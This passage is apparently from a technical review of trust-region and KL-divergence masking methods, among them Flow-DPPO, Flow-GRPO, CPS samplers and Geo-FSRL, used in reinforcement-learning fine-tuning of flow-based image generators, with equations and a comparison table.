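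The CPS runs in the main comparison used a threshold of 0.000001, ten times that of the standard sampler. Ping and colleagues attribute the difference to the samplers' different KL scales. But with evenly spaced steps, the formulas give CPS only 1.3 to 1.4 times as much KL divergence as the standard sampler for the same velocity change in the first half of denoising. CPS therefore had a looser limit if both thresholds apply to the same normalized quantity.

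Without the direction condition, the mask blocked every sample beyond the threshold and training collapsed. According to Ping and colleagues, blocking all of these samples leaves nothing to bring the model back within the threshold. The method therefore needs the direction condition, even though this condition depends on the noisy ratio the method was meant to avoid.

They also tested how well each method works when images are reused. The standard setting generates 64 groups of 16 images and trains on them once. The two alternatives train twice on either 64 or 32 groups, and using 32 halves the number of images generated. With reuse, Flow-GRPO and Flow-CPS levelled off or got worse, while both versions of Flow-DPPO kept improving. Reuse gives the model more time to move away from the one that generated the images, so a working trust region should help most in these settings.

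In describing these runs, Ping and colleagues equate two passes with two consecutive gradient steps, which implies one step in the standard setting. With one step, every ratio is 1 and every KL divergence is 0, so neither clipping nor the mask could act. Elsewhere they describe splitting each batch into several mini-batches, which would allow the mask to act, but they don't say how many, so we can't tell how often it acted in the main comparison.

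Reusing samples can also work with ordinary clipping if the trainer corrects for their age, as OP-GRPO does. Zhang and colleagues report that OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final performance with about 34% of the training steps on average.

### Does the ratio give the right direction?

A ratio above 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a good image will push the model further away. The gradient pulls the current mean towards the sample, so the KL divergence grows only if the sample lies further out than the mean along the direction of the update. Ping and colleagues work this out in an appendix. To first order, an update increases the KL divergence when

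A·(log r − KL) > 0

The mask instead checks the sign of A·(r − 1), which has the same sign as A·log r. The two tests disagree when the log-ratio is between 0 and the KL divergence. In that range, the mask blocks good images that would reduce the divergence and keeps bad images that would increase it. The table shows the share of fresh samples, calculated from the normal distribution, that each test would block once the KL divergence is above the threshold.

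| λ | Current test, good images | Current test, bad images | First-order test, good images | First-order test, bad images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 48% | 52% | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 16% | 84% |
| 9 | 7% | 93% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Near the threshold, the tests give the same result on almost 98% of samples, and Flow-DPPO blocks good and bad images about equally often. If the first update moves the model far past the threshold, Flow-DPPO's mask leaves most good images unblocked, as Flow-GRPO's clip does. The better test would increase this imbalance between good and bad images, because most good images pull the model back when it has moved far.

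Experiments with language models also cast doubt on *GRPO-Guard*'s explanation that unchecked good samples cause over-optimization. Qi and colleagues took a training run that otherwise collapsed and stabilized it by blocking only updates from bad samples whose token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5, which were at most 0.5% of all updates. This shows that updates from bad samples can be the ones that destabilize training, though language models may differ from image generators in this respect.

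Ping and colleagues also propose a full predictive mask, which estimates the KL divergence after the next update and blocks the sample if the estimate exceeds the limit. This could stop a large step before the model crosses the limit, but it requires an estimate of the effective learning rate. It also assumes the mean can move freely, although every sample changes the same network. Ping and colleagues did not test either version.

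Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a first-order version for language models in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*. Zhou was also a lead author of Flow-DPPO. In 61 trials, each with about 1,435 tokens beyond the threshold, the ratio test and the predictive test gave different results for only about 82. The divergence later rose for 36.9% of the disputed tokens that the ratio test kept and 34.2% of those that the predictive test kept. Zhou and colleagues report better training results with the predictive mask, but this effect on individual decisions is small.

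### What a KL limit leaves out

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that DPPO's mask acts only after the policy has left the trust region. Blocking a gradient at that point doesn't move the model back, so Flow-DPPO depends on gradients from other samples to do so, and these may instead move the model further out. A penalty on the KL divergence would pull the mean back directly, as the primal-dual controller in *λ-Controlled GRPO* does.

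Like clipping, the KL limit doesn't stop drift from building up over many batches. Ping and colleagues found that on FLUX2-9B, a moderate penalty on distance from the pretrained model still reduced early reward hacking and improved the final GenEval2 score.

Another objection is that KL divergence measures the size of a change, not its effect on the image. At a given step, two velocity changes of equal size have the same KL divergence even if one improves the layout and the other exaggerates the contrast. *NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that three other post-training methods lengthened the velocity vectors by 5 to 15% and made the images too sharp and too saturated. Penalizing only the excess length improved quality and preserved most of the reward gain. The paper did not test the penalty on Flow-GRPO, whose loss has a different form, but its results show that the kind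 of change matters as well as its size.

One KL threshold also permits different velocity changes at different steps. With equal step lengths, Flow-GRPO's schedule allows a velocity change nine times larger at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.1. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning*, address the sampler instead of the clip. They keep the total noise that CPS prescribes but choose the split between old and fresh noise that minimizes the KL divergence for a given velocity change. The minimum is

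KL = (t − t′)(t + t′ − 2t·t′)·|Δv|² / (2t′²)

For the same velocity change, this is still 64 times larger for the step from t = 0.2 to 0.1 than for the step from 0.9 to 0.8, as with ordinary CPS. Wu and colleagues therefore add weights to equalize the gradients, and they keep the clipped ratio. Their method, Geo-FSRL, achieved higher final rewards than Flow-GRPO and Flow-CPS on image and video models that generate in four steps.

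*JKO-GRPO* uses another measure, the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far probability has to move. For two Gaussians of equal width, it equals |d| regardless of the step noise, so a limit on it would not tighten automatically at low-noise steps. The method is for robot control, and its results don't show which distance suits image generators.
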